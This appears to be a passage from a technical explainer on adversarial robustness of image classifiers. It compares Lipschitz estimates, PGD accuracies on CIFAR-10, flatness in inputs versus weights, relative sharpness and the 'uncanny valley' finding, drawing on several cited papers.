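### How steep are the outputs across the ball?

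Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured steepness with a search instead of random points. For each test image x, they looked for the point x′ in the ball that maximizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f is the list of the network's outputs. This is the total change in the outputs divided by the largest change to any pixel value. The average over all test images is the *empirical local Lipschitz constant*, an estimate of how fast the outputs can change near an image. The search takes ten gradient steps, and if it misses the steepest point, the estimate is too low.

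The table gives CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031 under a ten-step PGD attack. The last column is the test accuracy plus the published gap between training and test accuracy.

| Training | Lipschitz estimate | Clean, test | PGD, test | PGD, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 25.26 |
| LLR | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 26.55 |
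| Adversarial | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 93.45 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 91.23 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and TRADES produce considerably smoother networks than the gradient penalty and LLR do. That is true for adversarial training on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, where its estimate was 288, compared with 887 for the gradient penalty and 4,796 for LLR. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient penalty's estimate was within 10% of adversarial training's, but its robust accuracy was half as high.

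The penalized network may be less robust because its outputs for different classes are closer together, not because it is steeper inside the ball. Yang and colleagues prove that a prediction is safe within a distance r if no output changes faster than 1/r and the correct class's output is at least 2 higher than every other. More generally, if the outputs change at a rate of at most C, the guarantee requires a gap greater than 2Cr. Halving both the steepness and the gaps therefore doesn't make a network more robust, as in the earlier temperature example.

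The last column helps show whether penalties protect a network only at its training points. The penalized network classifies 94.9% of clean training images correctly, but PGD reduces this to 25.3%. For most training images, then, the network classifies the image itself correctly but misclassifies some nearby point. Adversarial training, by contrast, protects the region around 93% of the training images, but much of that protection does not extend to new images.

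These figures probably understate what both penalties can do. Yang and colleagues used Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference code for the gradient penalty, but Finlay and Oberman's best network kept 41% accuracy at nearly the same radius. Yang and colleagues wrote their own implementation of LLR, which kept 14.6% accuracy under a multi-targeted attack, far below the 52.8% that Qin and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues also trained each network only once.

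A network can classify the images correctly without being steep inside the ball around each one. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, almost seven times ε, so the balls around them do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that some function changes slowly inside every ball and still classifies every image correctly. Its output has to change between the classes, but it can do so outside the balls. They also trained a network with access to the test images, and it kept 99.99% accuracy under attack. This shows that a standard network can be this robust on these particular images, but not how to train one that is equally robust on images it has never seen.

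### Flatness in the weights is a different property

Many papers on "flat minima" are about whether the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, not when the input does. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this kind of flatness for the loss on adversarial images. Across all the networks they trained, they found a correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robustness on test images. But smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU made networks flatter in the weights without clearly making them more robust.

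Flatness in the input and flatness in the weights can conflict. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Kanai and colleagues which concludes that smoothness in the input makes the loss less flat in the weights. A result about one kind of flatness therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

They are related, though. In a linear model, making every pixel value 1% larger has the same effect as making every weight 1% larger. In a deep network, a similar exchange works at the last layer, which turns a list of internal features φ into logits. Walter and colleagues measure flatness there by *relative sharpness*:

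‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

Here w is the last layer's weights and pⱼ is the probability of class j. The sum times ‖φ‖² is the trace of the Hessian with respect to w, which is the total of its eigenvalues. For weights of a given size, a low value therefore means low curvature in the weights.

This formula depends on the probabilities in much the same way as the formula for input curvature in a ReLU network. Both kinds of curvature shrink when the network becomes confident, whether or not its answer is right.

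### Flat, confident and wrong

Walter and colleagues tracked relative sharpness during PGD attacks on four kinds of network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, sharpness rose for about three steps, until the attack had changed the predicted class. It then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. They call this flat region an "uncanny valley" because the network is as stable there as at a clean image but misclassifies the input.

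Adversarial training moved this flat region further from the data points. When the training radius was 6/255 or more, a 20-step attack at 12/255 did not get past the sharp region. A 50-step attack at 24/255 reached flat regions on some adversarially trained networks, but 24/255 is three times the usual radius.

"Flat" here means that the loss has little curvature, not that it is level. A follow-up paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), describes the gradients in these regions as nearly vanishing. High confidence would have that effect if the loss were computed for the class the network predicts. If the loss is computed for the true class, confidence in a wrong answer leaves the gradient at full strength, because the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the true class's probability p is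 small. The loss in the valley can therefore be a straight, steep slope, with little curvature to penalize.

The follow-up paper also shows how flatness can mislead at clean images. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights in a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50, which has the same effect as changing the temperature and leaves every decision unchanged. They measured the loss along a fixed set of weak attacks. The loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant up to a "take-off point" and then rose sharply. The larger factor widened the flat region around the image without moving the nearest adversarial example.

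Their theory reaches a similar limit. For an image that the network has fitted well, they bound the rise in loss at a Euclidean distance δ by

δ²B²κ / 2r² + δ³B⁶km / 24r³

where κ is the relative sharpness, B limits how fast the features can change with the input, r is the smallest length of the feature list, k is the number of classes and m the number of features. Reducing κ to zero removes only the first term. With B = r = 1, ten classes and 512 features, the loss could still rise by 0.69 at a distance of about 0.15, as far as this bound can guarantee. If B doubles, the guaranteed distance falls to a quarter of that. Flatness in the last layer therefore has to come with features that change slowly, and relative sharpness does not measure how fast they change.

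The loss of a gradient-penalized network is flat around some of the clean images it misclassifies. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared input gradients on clean images that their networks misclassified. The PGD-trained network almost always had a large gradient on these images, while a network trained with a slightly stronger gradient penalty often had a small one. The penalty applies to every training image, including those the network gets wrong, so it can make wrong answers stable too. A large gradient is therefore a useful sign of a possible error in the PGD-trained network, but it would miss many of the penalized network's errors.
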